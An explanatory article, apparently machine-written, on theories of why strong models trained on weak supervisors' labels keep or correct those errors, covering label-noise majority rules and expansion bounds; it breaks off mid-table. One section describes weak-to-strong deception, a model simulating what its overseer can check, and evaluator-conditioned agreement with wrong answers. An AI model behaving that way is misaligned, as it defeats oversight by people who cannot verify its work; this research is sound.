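# Where Strong Students Keep Weak Supervisors' Errors: Theories of Weak-to-Strong Generalization

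## Weak supervisors, strong students and errors that follow the supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable pretrained model to become more accurate than the weaker model, rule or person whose labels it learned from. The trained model usually corrects some of its supervisor's mistakes and repeats others. Researchers have proposed several theories to predict which ones it will repeat.

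Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the name and the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to use present-day models to study a future problem, in which people have to train models whose work they cannot reliably check. So they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. In predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

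### The set-up

The experimenter first trains a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor or teacher, on correct labels for some task. The supervisor then labels inputs it wasn't trained on, and because it is weak, some of these pseudolabels are wrong. Next, the experimenter trains a more capable pretrained model, the strong student, on these inputs and their pseudolabels. Finally, the experimenter trains a second copy of the same pretrained model on correct labels. This copy is the strong ceiling, the reference for what the student could have achieved.

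A weak supervisor can be a set of simple rules rather than a neural network. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give the example of two crude sentiment rules that label a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". All other documents get no label. A student trained on these labels (pseudolabels) can improve on the rules in two ways. It can be right more often than the rules on the documents they label (pseudolabel correction), and it can do well on the documents that contain neither word (coverage expansion). A document that the rules mislabel gets the same wrong label every time, so common statistical models of label noise, in which a random process corrupts correct labels, do not describe these errors.

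Whether the teacher's errors get corrected depends heavily on the student. A bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words occur, can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then reproduces every pseudolabel, including the mistakes, and is useless on the unlabelled documents. Lang and colleagues report that a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation, trained on the same pseudolabels, does better than the rules. Theorists disagree about what keeps this second student from copying the pseudolabels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the existing explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student: a richer representation than the teacher's, heavier or differently structured regularization (a constraint on how the model may fit its data),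 or a training run that stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score a student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test inputs, the student on 72% and the ceiling on 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that imitates its supervisor perfectly, errors included, scores 0. EleutherAI, a research group that has run its own weak-to-strong experiments, points out that such imitation differs from overfitting to individual training examples, since PGR is measured on a separate test set. The student has learned the supervisor's pattern of errors and repeats it on new inputs.

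PGR does not measure where the errors fall. With the accuracies above, the supervisor would be wrong on 40 of 100 yes-or-no test inputs and the student on 28. All 28 student errors could be among the supervisor's 40, in which case the student has fixed 12 mistakes and made no new ones. Or the student's errors could be unrelated to the supervisor's, in which case about 11 would fall on inputs the supervisor got wrong and about 17 on inputs it got right. PGR is 0.6 in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who has to rely on the student, because in the first case nobody could use the supervisor to catch any of the student's errors.

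A supervisor error that the student reproduces on new inputs is an inherited error. Counting every shared error as inherited slightly overstates inheritance, because some inputs are hard for every model. In the example, the ceiling still fails on 20 inputs even though it was trained without wrong labels. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, address this by comparing the student with the ceiling instead of with the truth. Their prediction gap is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, and it separates the harm done by weak labels from the strong model's own limits.

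### Two explanations for errors that follow the supervisor

Burns and colleagues found that their students imitated some supervisor errors. If a student's errors do cluster on its supervisor's failures, this could happen in at least two ways, which differ a good deal in how worrying they are.

The simpler explanation is that the student fitted wrong labels. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) give the example of an annotator who sorts pictures into cats and dogs and consistently labels all poodles as cats. A network trained on these labels will probably classify new poodles as cats too. Its errors match the annotator's, but it need not contain any information about the annotator. It would have learned the same false thing about poodles from a faulty labelling script.

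The other explanation requires a supervisor model, meaning an internal representation of what the supervisor knows or would say, which the student uses to compute its output. A large language model surely has some information about what people tend to believe, but that information counts as a supervisor model only if the student's answers depend on it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports on a contest the Center (ARC) ran on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. The standard case is a thought experiment in which a camera points at a diamond on a pedestal. In one world the diamond is safe. In the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the picture looks the same. The AI is asked whether the diamond is still there. A "direct translator" reports what the AI itself predicts has happened,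 so it answers yes in the first world and no in the second. A "human simulator" works out what a person looking at the picture would conclude, so it answers yes in both. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines the simulator more exactly as one that translates the observations correctly into the human's model of the world, then fills in everything unobserved by inference within that model. Training on cases that people can judge correctly would reward the direct translator and the human simulator equally.

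A student with a model of its supervisor can therefore be right wherever the supervisor can check and wrong elsewhere, even though it has the correct answer available in both cases. The two explanations differ on inputs where the supervisor would be mistaken but which don't resemble any mislabelled training example. There is reason to expect an error on these inputs if the student uses an accurate model of the supervisor to produce its answer, but no particular reason if it has only fitted the labels.

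In practice the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, describe a more specific version of the second, which they call weak-to-strong deception. In their example, a strong model notices during training that its supervisor does not know about amphetamine, then misbehaves on questions about methamphetamine, a similar gap in the supervisor's knowledge. One of their tests took the inputs that a strong model got right after training on correct labels but wrong after training on the weak model's labels, and measured what share fell where the strong model was confident and the weak one was not. This share rose with the student's capability. Stronger students may deceive more, or a larger fraction of the wrong labels may fall in that region when the student is stronger. Yang and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the two possibilities.

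*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) separates confident student errors on inputs where the supervisor is uncertain from those on inputs where the supervisor is confidently wrong. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show which mechanism caused an error, because either mechanism could produce errors on both kinds of input.

Finding the right answer inside the student doesn't settle the matter either. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors if and only if "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, on a standard measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones.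 A network can therefore represent the correct answer and still output a wrong one. A student that has fitted "poodles are cats" might do this too, with its old knowledge intact.

Models can use a description of their evaluator when given one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge users' answers to one-digit additions, with a reward that partly favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the label described a strict evaluator, a setting left out of training, and the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, against 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Six of nine training runs produced models that followed the label strongly, and three did not. An ordinary weak-to-strong student gets no such description and would have to infer its supervisor's limits from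 the pseudolabels, which is much harder. Burns and colleagues thought their own students might lack the features needed to imitate a small language model. They expected future models to have detailed representations of human behaviour, so such imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be later.

### What a theory can predict

To decide how much the simpler explanation covers, we need a theory that predicts where a student fitted to the supervisor's labels will still make errors. Theories of weak-to-strong generalization give either an upper bound on the student's total error rate, an exact statement of which component of the supervisor's error the student inherits, or a map of the inputs on which errors remain. Most results are of the first two kinds.

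Bounds are the most common. Lang and colleagues set out to bound the student's error on the true labels over the whole input space. A second family of bounds starts from the "misfit", the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the labels it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) writes the basic inequality as

student error ≤ supervisor error − (misfit − ε)

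where ε is a residual that vanishes in an ideal case. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. It is an odd-looking result, since it rewards the student for failing at its training objective, but under the right assumptions the failure consists of refusing the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds lower bounds for classification. Other work gives the rate at which the total shrinks. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive a setting in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. All of these concern the total. A bound of 0.20 holds equally well whether the errors are scattered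 or packed into one topic.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. If f is the true function and e is the supervisor's error, the pseudolabels are f + e. In the main case, training projects these labels onto the functions that the student's representation can express. If P is this projection and the student can express f, the student learns f + Pe. It inherits the expressible part of the error, Pe, in full and loses the rest, e − Pe. Under squared loss, the mean squares of these two parts add up to the supervisor's error, so a supervisor with mean squared error 10, of which 8 lies outside what the student can express, produces a student with error 2. The improvement of 8 is also the mean squared disagreement between student and supervisor, so here the misfit inequality becomes an equality with ε = 0.

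The size of the supervisor's error therefore does very little to determine the student's error. Li and Cai compare two cases in which the supervisors have the same mean squared error, 5, divided into larger and smaller components in the same proportions. The student's own error is 3 when it cannot represent the largest component and 6 when it can. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same pattern in high-dimensional linear regression, where the student inherits the supervisor's error one-to-one inside the subspace it has learned and suppresses it outside that subspace.

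Finding the inputs where the student errs takes more than knowing which component of the supervisor's error it inherits. In principle, evaluating Pe at every input would give the student's error there, but that requires knowing e, and therefore the truth. Li and Cai construct two worlds that share all their inputs, pseudolabels and trained students. The student of a given supervisor has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can tell the two worlds apart. Regression also differs from classification, where an inherited deviation matters only if it is large enough to flip the answer.

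Few theories predict which inputs a student will get wrong. In the clearest one, from Drory and colleagues, a network tends to predict whichever label is most common among the training examples near the test input, so errors remain where wrong labels locally outnumber right ones. Given the pseudolabels, the correct labels and a measure of nearness, this rule classifies individual inputs as safe or unsafe, so the simpler explanation can be tested directly. If all of a student's inherited errors fall where the wrong label was the most common one nearby, they can be explained without supposing that the student models its supervisor. Errors elsewhere that the strong ceiling doesn't also make would need a different explanation.

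## Why scattered label errors disappear and clustered ones persist

The rule that errors remain where wrong labels locally outnumber right ones comes from a much simpler learner, K-nearest neighbours, which *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor* (2016) traces back to 1951. This method only stores the labelled training examples until a new input arrives. It then finds the K examples closest to that input and predicts the most common label among them.

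### Counting the neighbours

Suppose there are two possible labels, and all K neighbours of a test input truly belong to the same class as the input. A careless annotator has flipped each neighbour's label with probability γ, independently of the others. The prediction is right if more than half of the neighbours still have their correct label. For odd K, Drory and colleagues give the probability of this as

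P(correct) = Σ C(K, n) (1 − γ)^n γ^(K − n), summed over n from (K + 1)/2 to K

where n is the number of neighbours with correct labels and C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n neighbours out of K.

With K = 11 and γ = 0.2, the average neighbourhood contains about two wrong labels, and it takes six to change the prediction. A training set with 20% wrong labels therefore produces a classifier that is wrong on only about 1.17% of inputs. The error rate falls as the neighbourhood grows, from the full 20% with K = 1 to 10.4% with K = 3 and about 0.1% with K = 21. If there are more than two labels, the correct one only has to be the most common, so it can win with less than half of the votes. The general formula adds up the probabilities of all the label counts in which the correct label wins.

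Now suppose the same 20% of wrong labels all lie in one region, and every label in that region is wrong. A test input well inside the region has wrong labels on all eleven of its neighbours, and one well outside has wrong labels on none. If test inputs fall in the region as often as training inputs do, accuracy is about 80%, no better than the training labels. A larger K doesn't help until the neighbourhoods reach well beyond the region.

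Not every label in a cluster has to be wrong for this to happen. The table below applies the formula with K = 11 to a training set in which 20% of the labels are wrong, varying how densely the wrong labels are packed. It ignores inputs near the edge of the affected region.

| Share of inputs affected | Wrong labels in that region | Wrong predictions in that region | Wrong predictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
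| All | 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| A half | 40% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| A third | 60% | 75.3% | 25.1% |
| A quarter | 80% | 98.8% | 24.7% |
| A fifth | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Whether wrong labels persist depends on whether they are locally sparse, meaning that correct labels outnumber them among similar inputs, or locally dense, meaning that they form the majority there. K-nearest neighbours removes nearly all sparse errors and keeps the dense ones. At high densities it even adds errors, because it also mislabels the correctly labelled inputs in the region. A pure cluster, where every label is wrong, is not the worst case because it has more wrong labels in each neighbourhood than a majority requires.

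### Evidence from image classifiers

Drory and colleagues proposed in 2018 that convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, behave in much the same way. When 20% of the training labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were wrong, their network reached about 100% accuracy if the errors were scattered and about 80% if they were concentrated.

To concentrate the errors, they first trained a network on correct labels and used its second-to-last layer to convert each training image into a list of 256 numbers. They split each class into k clusters of images with similar numbers, picked one cluster per class, and gave all of its images the same wrong label. Ten clusters per class gave roughly 10% wrong labels, and two gave roughly 50%. With these clustered errors, accuracy fell in step with the share of wrong labels. With scattered errors, accuracy held up until the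 noise approached 50% if each class had a single designated wrong label, and until it approached 90% if the wrong labels were random. We would expect this from vote counting, since random errors split the wrong votes among nine digits.

An annotator who calls every poodle a cat produces clustered errors, since a new poodle's nearest neighbours are other poodles labelled "cat". If the annotator had mislabelled the same number of dogs at random, most of the poodle's neighbours would be labelled "dog" and the network would probably get it right.

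Drory and colleagues also found that a network's softmax output, the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels, roughly matches the mix of labels among nearby training examples. If an experimenter redraws 30% of the labels at random from ten classes, the correct label should make up about 73% of a typical neighbourhood and each other label about 3%. The networks' outputs had approximately this form. When the errors were concentrated, the output depended on whether the test image came from the clean or the mislabelled region.

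This is weaker evidence for the nearest-neighbour account than it may seem. The usual training objective rewards a network for outputting the probability of each label given the input, so any network that fits scattered noise well should output about 73% and 3%, however it works internally. Drory and colleagues also compared the softmax output directly with label counts among the nearest neighbours and found a close match. However, they chose the number of neighbours separately for each test image, using whichever value from 10 to 300 matched best, and the network in this test had trained on correct labels.

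A network doesn't look up neighbours, so something in training has to produce the same effect. Drory and colleagues discuss an explanation by Rolnick and colleagues, who argue that in each training step the updates from randomly wrong labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while the updates from correct labels add up. In a cluster of poodles labelled "cat", the wrong updates would also add up.

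### Where the formula fits and where it doesn't

Drory and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with the accuracy of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. In most cases the measured accuracy followed the predicted curve quite closely as they added scattered noise, and different types of noise gave recognisably different curves. The formula doesn't explain some smaller deviations. They call the formula a first-order approximation for networks, less accurate than for actual nearest-neighbour classifiers.

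The test is also easier to pass than a prediction made in advance, because a network has no K. Drory and colleagues drew a family of curves for different values of K and checked whether the measured curve followed the family. The simple two-label formula also assumes that a network trained on correct labels would be almost perfect, which is true for MNIST but not for harder datasets, where a neighbourhood contains a mixture of classes even when every label is correct. For those datasets, the general formula needs an estimate of the mixture, which Drory and colleagues take from the softmax output of a network trained on correct labels.

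The formula assumes that each label in a neighbourhood is wrong independently, so it doesn't cover concentrated errors. The results on concentrated errors, which come only from MNIST and CIFAR-10, therefore support only the broader majority rule. The test conditions favoured that rule, because the clusters came from the features of a network much like the one under test. Drory and colleagues also stopped training early, using a held-out set, because a network that trains for too long may memorise individual wrong labels. A student that memorises them will keep locally sparse errors too, at least on its training inputs.

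### Where wrong labels do the most harm

A later paper dropped the explicit neighbours and worked with probabilities. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, write m*ₖ(x) for the probability that an input x truly belongs to class k, and ηᵢₖ(x) for the probability that a member of class i at x receives the label k. The probability of seeing label k at x in the noisy data is then

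mₖ(x) = Σᵢ ηᵢₖ(x) m*ᵢ(x)

The best possible classifier trained on unlimited noisy data picks the label with the largest mₖ(x). It gets an input of true class k wrong when

mₖ(x) < max mᵢ(x), taken over all i other than k

This is the majority rule with infinitely many neighbours, all at x, so it depends only on the noise at x, not on the overall share of wrong labels.

If the noise is the same everywhere, the condition gives a tipping point below which the classifier's accuracy barely drops and above which it collapses. With c classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, the tipping point is (c − 1)/c, or 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If each class has only s possible wrong labels, the tipping point is s/(s + 1) regardless of the number of classes, which is 50% when s = 1.

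Noise that varies with the input can do damage far below these levels, because it can pass the tipping point in one region while the average stays low. Oyen and colleagues argue that the most harmful flips create a new decision boundary far from the true one, by giving the most plausible wrong label to inputs that clearly belong to their class. Flips deep inside a class all go in the same direction, whereas flips near a true boundary go in both directions and partly cancel, because members of both classes are mixed there.

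They tested this by training a small neural network on artificial data, with points in a plane divided into up to ten classes. Flipping the labels of the clearest examples significantly lowered accuracy at 10% and 20% noise, although the network withstood evenly spread noise at those levels. They also tried making every label equally likely to be flipped, with only the choice of wrong label depending on the input. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those for ordinary class-dependent noise, so the location of the errors caused the harm. With more classes and five-dimensional data, the difference between the types of noise seemed to shrink.

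The results on photographs are much less dramatic. Oyen and colleagues made label flips on CIFAR-10 depend on each image's visual similarity to other classes, then trained networks with four methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. At 40% noise, accuracy averaged about 77% across the methods and settings, compared with 78% for class-dependent noise. At 60% noise with a single wrong label per class, a method called CleanLab reached 32% accuracy with input-dependent noise and 22% with class-dependent noise. The tipping-point argument can explain this reversal, because class-dependent noise at 60% makes the wrong label more common everywhere, while input-dependent noise may leave some regions where most labels are correct. The experiment didn't test the worst case, since the flips followed visual similarity and did not target the clearest examples.

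### Fine-tuned language models

Both papers predate most work on fine-tuning language models with labels written by other language models. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides one of the more direct recent comparisons of scattered and clustered errors. Khan and Misri fine-tuned a language encoder of about 395 million parameters to answer questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A larger language model had written the 2,818 training examples. With unaltered labels, the encoder answered 86.9% of test items correctly. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing the same share with the option that trained models most often confused with the correct one lowered it by 7.4 points.

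With clear-cut classes, neither change should do much, because correct labels still make up about 80% of the vote. But suppose a message is ambiguous, so that 55% of similar messages are labeled with the correct option and 45% with its closest rival, and a fifth of each option's labels then change. If the correct option's lost labels go to the rival, and the rival's go to a third option, the shares become 44% and 47% and the prediction flips. If the lost labels scatter over eleven other options, the shares are about 45% and 37%, and the prediction survives. Oyen and colleagues' condition would therefore predict the direction of Khan and Misri's result. That result is still weak evidence, because it comes from one training run for each type of noise and only synthetic messages. The experiment also doesn't test the poodle case, because its wrong labels depended on the class and were not clustered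 by input.

The change in the encoder's confidence resembles Drory and colleagues' softmax finding. Its average confidence was about 93% with unaltered labels, 71% with 20% random errors and 54% with 40%, although it was still right on 78% of test items at the 40% error rate. It seems to have learned from the noisy labels roughly how often such labels are wrong. Khan and Misri point out that their training procedure is another possible cause, because it also adjusts confidence on a set of examples containing the same share of wrong labels.

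Language models' labelling errors do not seem to be random. Khan and Misri had a second language model label the test items. On 16 of the 33 multiple-choice items where it disagreed with the reference answer, it chose the commonly confused option. Random choice among the wrong options would give about 9. The count ranges from 11 to 18 depending on how they identify the confused options. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studied models that learn from such labels to find names in text. Training methods meant to tolerate errors worked best when they matched the error pattern of the model that produced the labels, and no single pattern was common to all the labelling models.

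Other recent work does not examine how errors are distributed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared wrong labels with spelling and grammar mistakes in GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2, and found that wrong labels did the most damage, but it did not vary their distribution. *REALM* (2026) assumes that models learn unreliable annotators' errors during ordinary fine-tuning, and it describes each annotator by a single number, the probability that their label is correct. If a tenth of the pictures show poodles, an annotator who mislabels every poodle and nothing else would score 0.9, the same as one who mislabels a random tenth of all pictures. The majority rule predicts that the student will copy the first annotator's errors but not most of the second's.

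None of these language-model studies compares scattered wrong labels with the same number of wrong labels clustered by input. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) comes closer. It uses language models to generate realistic input-dependent errors and matches the error rate across types of noise, but its classifiers work on networks of linked items and are not fine-tuned language models.

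### Applying the rule to a weak supervisor

To apply the majority rule to a strong student, we need to know which inputs count as near each other. Drory and colleagues could compare pixels for MNIST, but they had to use a trained network's features for harder images. The choice of representation can determine whether an error is sparse or dense. For example, the rule that labels every document containing "incredible" as positive gives the wrong label to a scathing review that mentions "incredible" boredom. In a representation organised by vocabulary, the review's neighbours are other documents containing "incredible", most of them labelled positive, so the error stays. In a representation organised by meaning, many of its labelled neighbours are scathing reviews that contain "horrible" and have the correct label, so they may outvote the wrong one.

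It is easy to explain any result after the fact by choosing a measure of similarity that puts the surviving errors in clusters. A fair test has to fix the measure beforehand. The pretrained student's features, taken before any training on pseudolabels, are a natural choice, although fine-tuning may change them.

A weak supervisor, unlike the careless annotator in the formula, gets the same inputs wrong every time, so in Oyen and colleagues' notation the probability of a wrong label at any input x is either 0 or 1. Their ideal classifier, which has unlimited data and can tell every input apart, would reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes.

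A student can outvote a deterministic supervisor only if it treats some inputs the supervisor labels correctly as similar to others the supervisor mislabels. The vote is then across these similar inputs, and the fraction the supervisor mislabels replaces γ. The binomial percentages no longer apply, because errors on similar inputs tend to occur together, but it still matters whether right labels outnumber wrong ones. Work on expansion, which concerns how sets of inputs connect to their neighbours, turns this into a guarantee without assuming independent errors.

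Errors that aren't random can thus still look scattered to the student if the labels switch between right and wrong over shorter distances than the student can resolve. Bar, Drory and Giryes describe a similar effect in terms of smoothness in *A Spectral Perspective of DNN Robustness to Label Noise*. Conventional training favours functions that change gradually from one input to the next, which suppresses the rapid variation that mostly characterises noise. This doesn't help when a supervisor mislabels all poodles, because its errors vary too slowly across inputs.

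## Pseudolabel correction through neighbouring inputs

A theory that derives a guarantee from a vote across similar inputs has to specify how consistently the student answers those inputs and how closely the correctly labelled inputs are connected to the mislabelled ones. Lang and colleagues specify both and use them to bound the student's true error.

### Cells, neighbours and expansion

The theory divides the covered inputs, meaning those that the supervisor labels, into cells whose inputs all have the same true label. (A companion theorem deals with the inputs that the supervisor does not label.) The simplest choice is one cell per class, such as all covered negative film reviews. Within a cell, an input is good if its pseudolabel is correct and bad if it is wrong. The supervisor's error rate α in a cell is the share of inputs that are bad, and the theory assumes that α lies strictly between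 0 and 1/2 in every cell.

The neighbourhood of an input x is the set of inputs that count as similar to it, such as everything within a fixed distance of x in some representation, or all fluent paraphrases of x. The only requirement is symmetry, meaning that if x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x. For example, a review that calls a film "an incredible burden" and a paraphrase that calls it "a horrible burden" are neighbours, but the sentiment rules mislabel the first and label the second correctly.

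A student is robust at x if it gives x and every neighbour of x the same answer.

Expansion measures how far the neighbours of one set spread over another. Take a set U of good inputs and let N(U) be all of their neighbours. The good inputs satisfy (c, q)-expansion towards the bad ones if every relevant U that contains more than a fraction q of the good inputs also satisfies

P(N(U) | bad) > c · P(U | good)

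The left side is the share of bad inputs with a neighbour in U. If c = 0.8 and U contains half of the good inputs, more than 40% of the bad inputs must have a neighbour in U. The parameter q exempts small sets, which might have no bad neighbours.

Lang and colleagues apply the condition only to relevant subsets, as it would be far too strong if it covered every subset. A subset is relevant if some student of the given type could produce it, meaning that it consists of the good inputs on which that student is both right and robust. The value of c therefore depends on the type of student as well as on the data, the supervisor and the choice of neighbourhood. A more flexible type of student can produce more sets, which can lower c but never raise it.

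### The theorem

For a given cell, let D be the rate at which the student disagrees with the pseudolabels, E its true error rate, and ρ the share of inputs at which it isn't robust. Theorem 4.1 has two conditions:

- The good inputs satisfy (c, q)-expansion towards the bad ones, with q < ¾(1 − 2α).
- The share of inputs where the student disagrees with the pseudolabel or isn't robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

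Under these conditions,

E ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] · ρ

Without any assumptions about neighbours, E is at most D + α, because the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the supervisor or where the supervisor is wrong. Expansion shrinks the α term and makes it negative once c exceeds 2/3. The last term accounts for inputs where the student is inconsistent. Its coefficient is 0.25 when α = 0.1 and 4 when α = 0.4, so inconsistency raises the bound much more when the supervisor makes more errors.

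If the student is robust everywhere, the bound guarantees that it improves on the supervisor whenever D is less than 1.5cα. All of these quantities are defined over the underlying input distribution, not the training sample, so D includes disagreement on inputs the student has never seen.

### Why copying errors is costly

Lang and colleagues describe such mistakes as "hard for the strong model to fit without incurring additional error". For example, suppose a cell contains 1,000 negative reviews, the supervisor mislabels 100 of them, and c = 0.8. Suppose also that the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with 100 of the 1,000 pseudolabels.

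Suppose the student gets m of the 900 good reviews wrong and the other 900 − m right. By expansion, more than a fraction 0.8 × (900 − m)/900 of the bad reviews have a neighbour among the good reviews it gets right. The student gives each of these bad reviews the same answer as its neighbour, and that answer is correct because every review in the cell is negative. The student therefore corrects more than 80 × (1 − m/900) of the supervisor's mistakes.

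Corrections and new mistakes are both disagreements with the supervisor, and with two possible labels they must add up to 100. If m were 50, there would be 50 corrections, but expansion requires more than 75. The largest m that works is 21, which leaves 79 corrections. The student then makes at most 42 errors, 21 new ones and 21 of the supervisor's 100.

Theorem 4.1 gives a bound of 8% for this example, or 80 errors, because it simplifies a tighter result. With ρ = 0, the tighter version is

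E ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1)] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

This gives 4.4%, which matches the count apart from rounding. It also applies to worse students, because the share of inputs where the student disagrees or isn't robust can be as high as 1 − q − α.

In the ideal case, c = 1 and q = 0, and the tighter bound becomes (D − α)/(1 − 2α). Lang and colleagues show that this is Blum and Mitchell's 1998 result on co-training, where two models use different parts of the same input. For example, a supervisor might guess a webpage's topic from the links that point to it, and a student from the words on the page. If the links and the words are independent given the true topic, the student can't distinguish pages the supervisor mislabels from pages on the same topic that the supervisor labels correctly. With α = 0.2 and D = 0.26, the student's error is at most 0.06/0.6, or 10%.

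Real data will rarely have such a convenient structure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to "overlap" points, which contain both a pattern that the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. Correct labels on these points can teach the student the harder pattern.

### A student that copies every label

The bound falls as D falls, so a student that copies its supervisor everywhere seems to get the best guarantee. That student's true error is α, but the bound is negative when D = 0, ρ = 0 and c = 0.8.

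This isn't a contradiction, because such a student can't be robust. In the example, it answers "positive" on the 100 bad reviews and "negative" on the 900 good ones. Its answer on a good review therefore differs from its answer on any bad neighbour, so among the good reviews it can be robust only at those with no bad neighbours. Expansion limits these to a fraction q of the good reviews, because any larger set would have neighbours among the bad ones. If q is 0.05, the student fails to be robust on at least 855 of the 1,000 reviews. The theorem applies only if that number is at most 285, so it doesn't cover this student.

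The bag-of-words classifier is a student of this kind. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, it matched the rules' accuracy exactly on the covered reviews of each class. Its answer changes when a paraphrase replaces "incredible" with "horrible", so it is inconsistent between neighbouring reviews where consistency would have helped it correct the rules' errors.

The theorem assumes that the student is robust but doesn't explain why it would be. To explain why a strong student doesn't copy wrong labels, we still have to explain why it treats paraphrases alike, which is easier for a pretrained language model than for a bag-of-words classifier. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* analyses a different case, in which students overfit and still generalise.

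### The earlier argument from self-training

Much of this reasoning comes from work on self-training, in which a model learns from the predictions of a previously trained model. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied a student that minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudolabels and its inconsistency between neighbours. They count two images as neighbours if slightly altering each one can produce the same image.

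Their expansion condition concerns sets of inputs from one class that are no larger than the supervisor's worst-case share of mistakes in a class. The neighbourhood of any such set must be at least c times as large as the set, with c above 3, and the supervisor must be wrong on less than a third of each class. If μ is the share of inputs for which a slight alteration can change the true class, then

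student error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] · supervisor error + [2c/(c − 1)] · μ

With c = 6, a supervisor error of 10% in every class and μ = 0.1%, the student's error is at most 4.2%.

The proof starts from a set V of inputs on which both supervisor and student are wrong. If V is larger than the supervisor's error divided by c − 1, its correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the inputs in V. A consistent student gives these neighbours the same wrong answers, which contradict their correct labels, so copying the mistakes in V reduces its overall agreement with the pseudolabels. This is majority voting again, applied to sets of inputs instead of single ones. The argument doesn't rule out a V smaller than the threshold, which is 2% of all inputs in the example. Allowing another 2% for new mistakes gives 4%, and μ accounts for the rest.

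Wei and colleagues also provide some direct evidence about which errors disappear. Two photographs in an ordinary training set are almost never close enough to be neighbours, so the researchers used images from a generative network, which can produce as many similar images as needed. They trained a classifier to sort the images into ten broad classes, with 93.7% accuracy. They then searched near each of 2,000 images for one that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of them, they found one that differed by an average of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the classifier was wrong on about 6.3% of all images, its mistakes had a neighbourhood roughly three times their own size. The experiment measured expansion only for the full set of mistakes, but the theorem requires it for every subset of that size or smaller.

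A new classifier trained on the first one's labels, with a penalty for inconsistency, reached 95.7% accuracy. It correctly classified 67% of the misclassified images that the search had found, none of which were in its training data. It corrected an image more often when that image was closer to the one where the search had started.

The neighbour argument predicts this, but there is another possible explanation. An image that needed only a small change to become misclassified probably lies near the first classifier's decision boundary, where almost any retraining could change the prediction.

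A second experiment isolates the effect of consistency. A network trained on MNIST correctly classified 57.3% of MNIST-M, a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. A fresh network trained on the first one's labels reached 60.7%, and adding a consistency penalty raised this to 79.8%. On five other pairs of datasets, the penalty added between 0.3 and 5.3 percentage points. These are single runs, but the penalty improved accuracy on all six pairs. Students trained without such a penalty would have to become consistent in some other way, such as through pretraining.

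### The test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their theorem on IMDb, which has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The supervisor is the pair of sentiment rules, which label only 6% of the reviews. If a review contains both rules' words, they use the more frequent one. The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts a text into a list of numbers. Lang and colleagues trained the classifier five times, each time on a different random 80% of the labelled reviews, and used no true labels, even to decide when to stop training.

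| Covered reviews | Negative (label 0) | Positive (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
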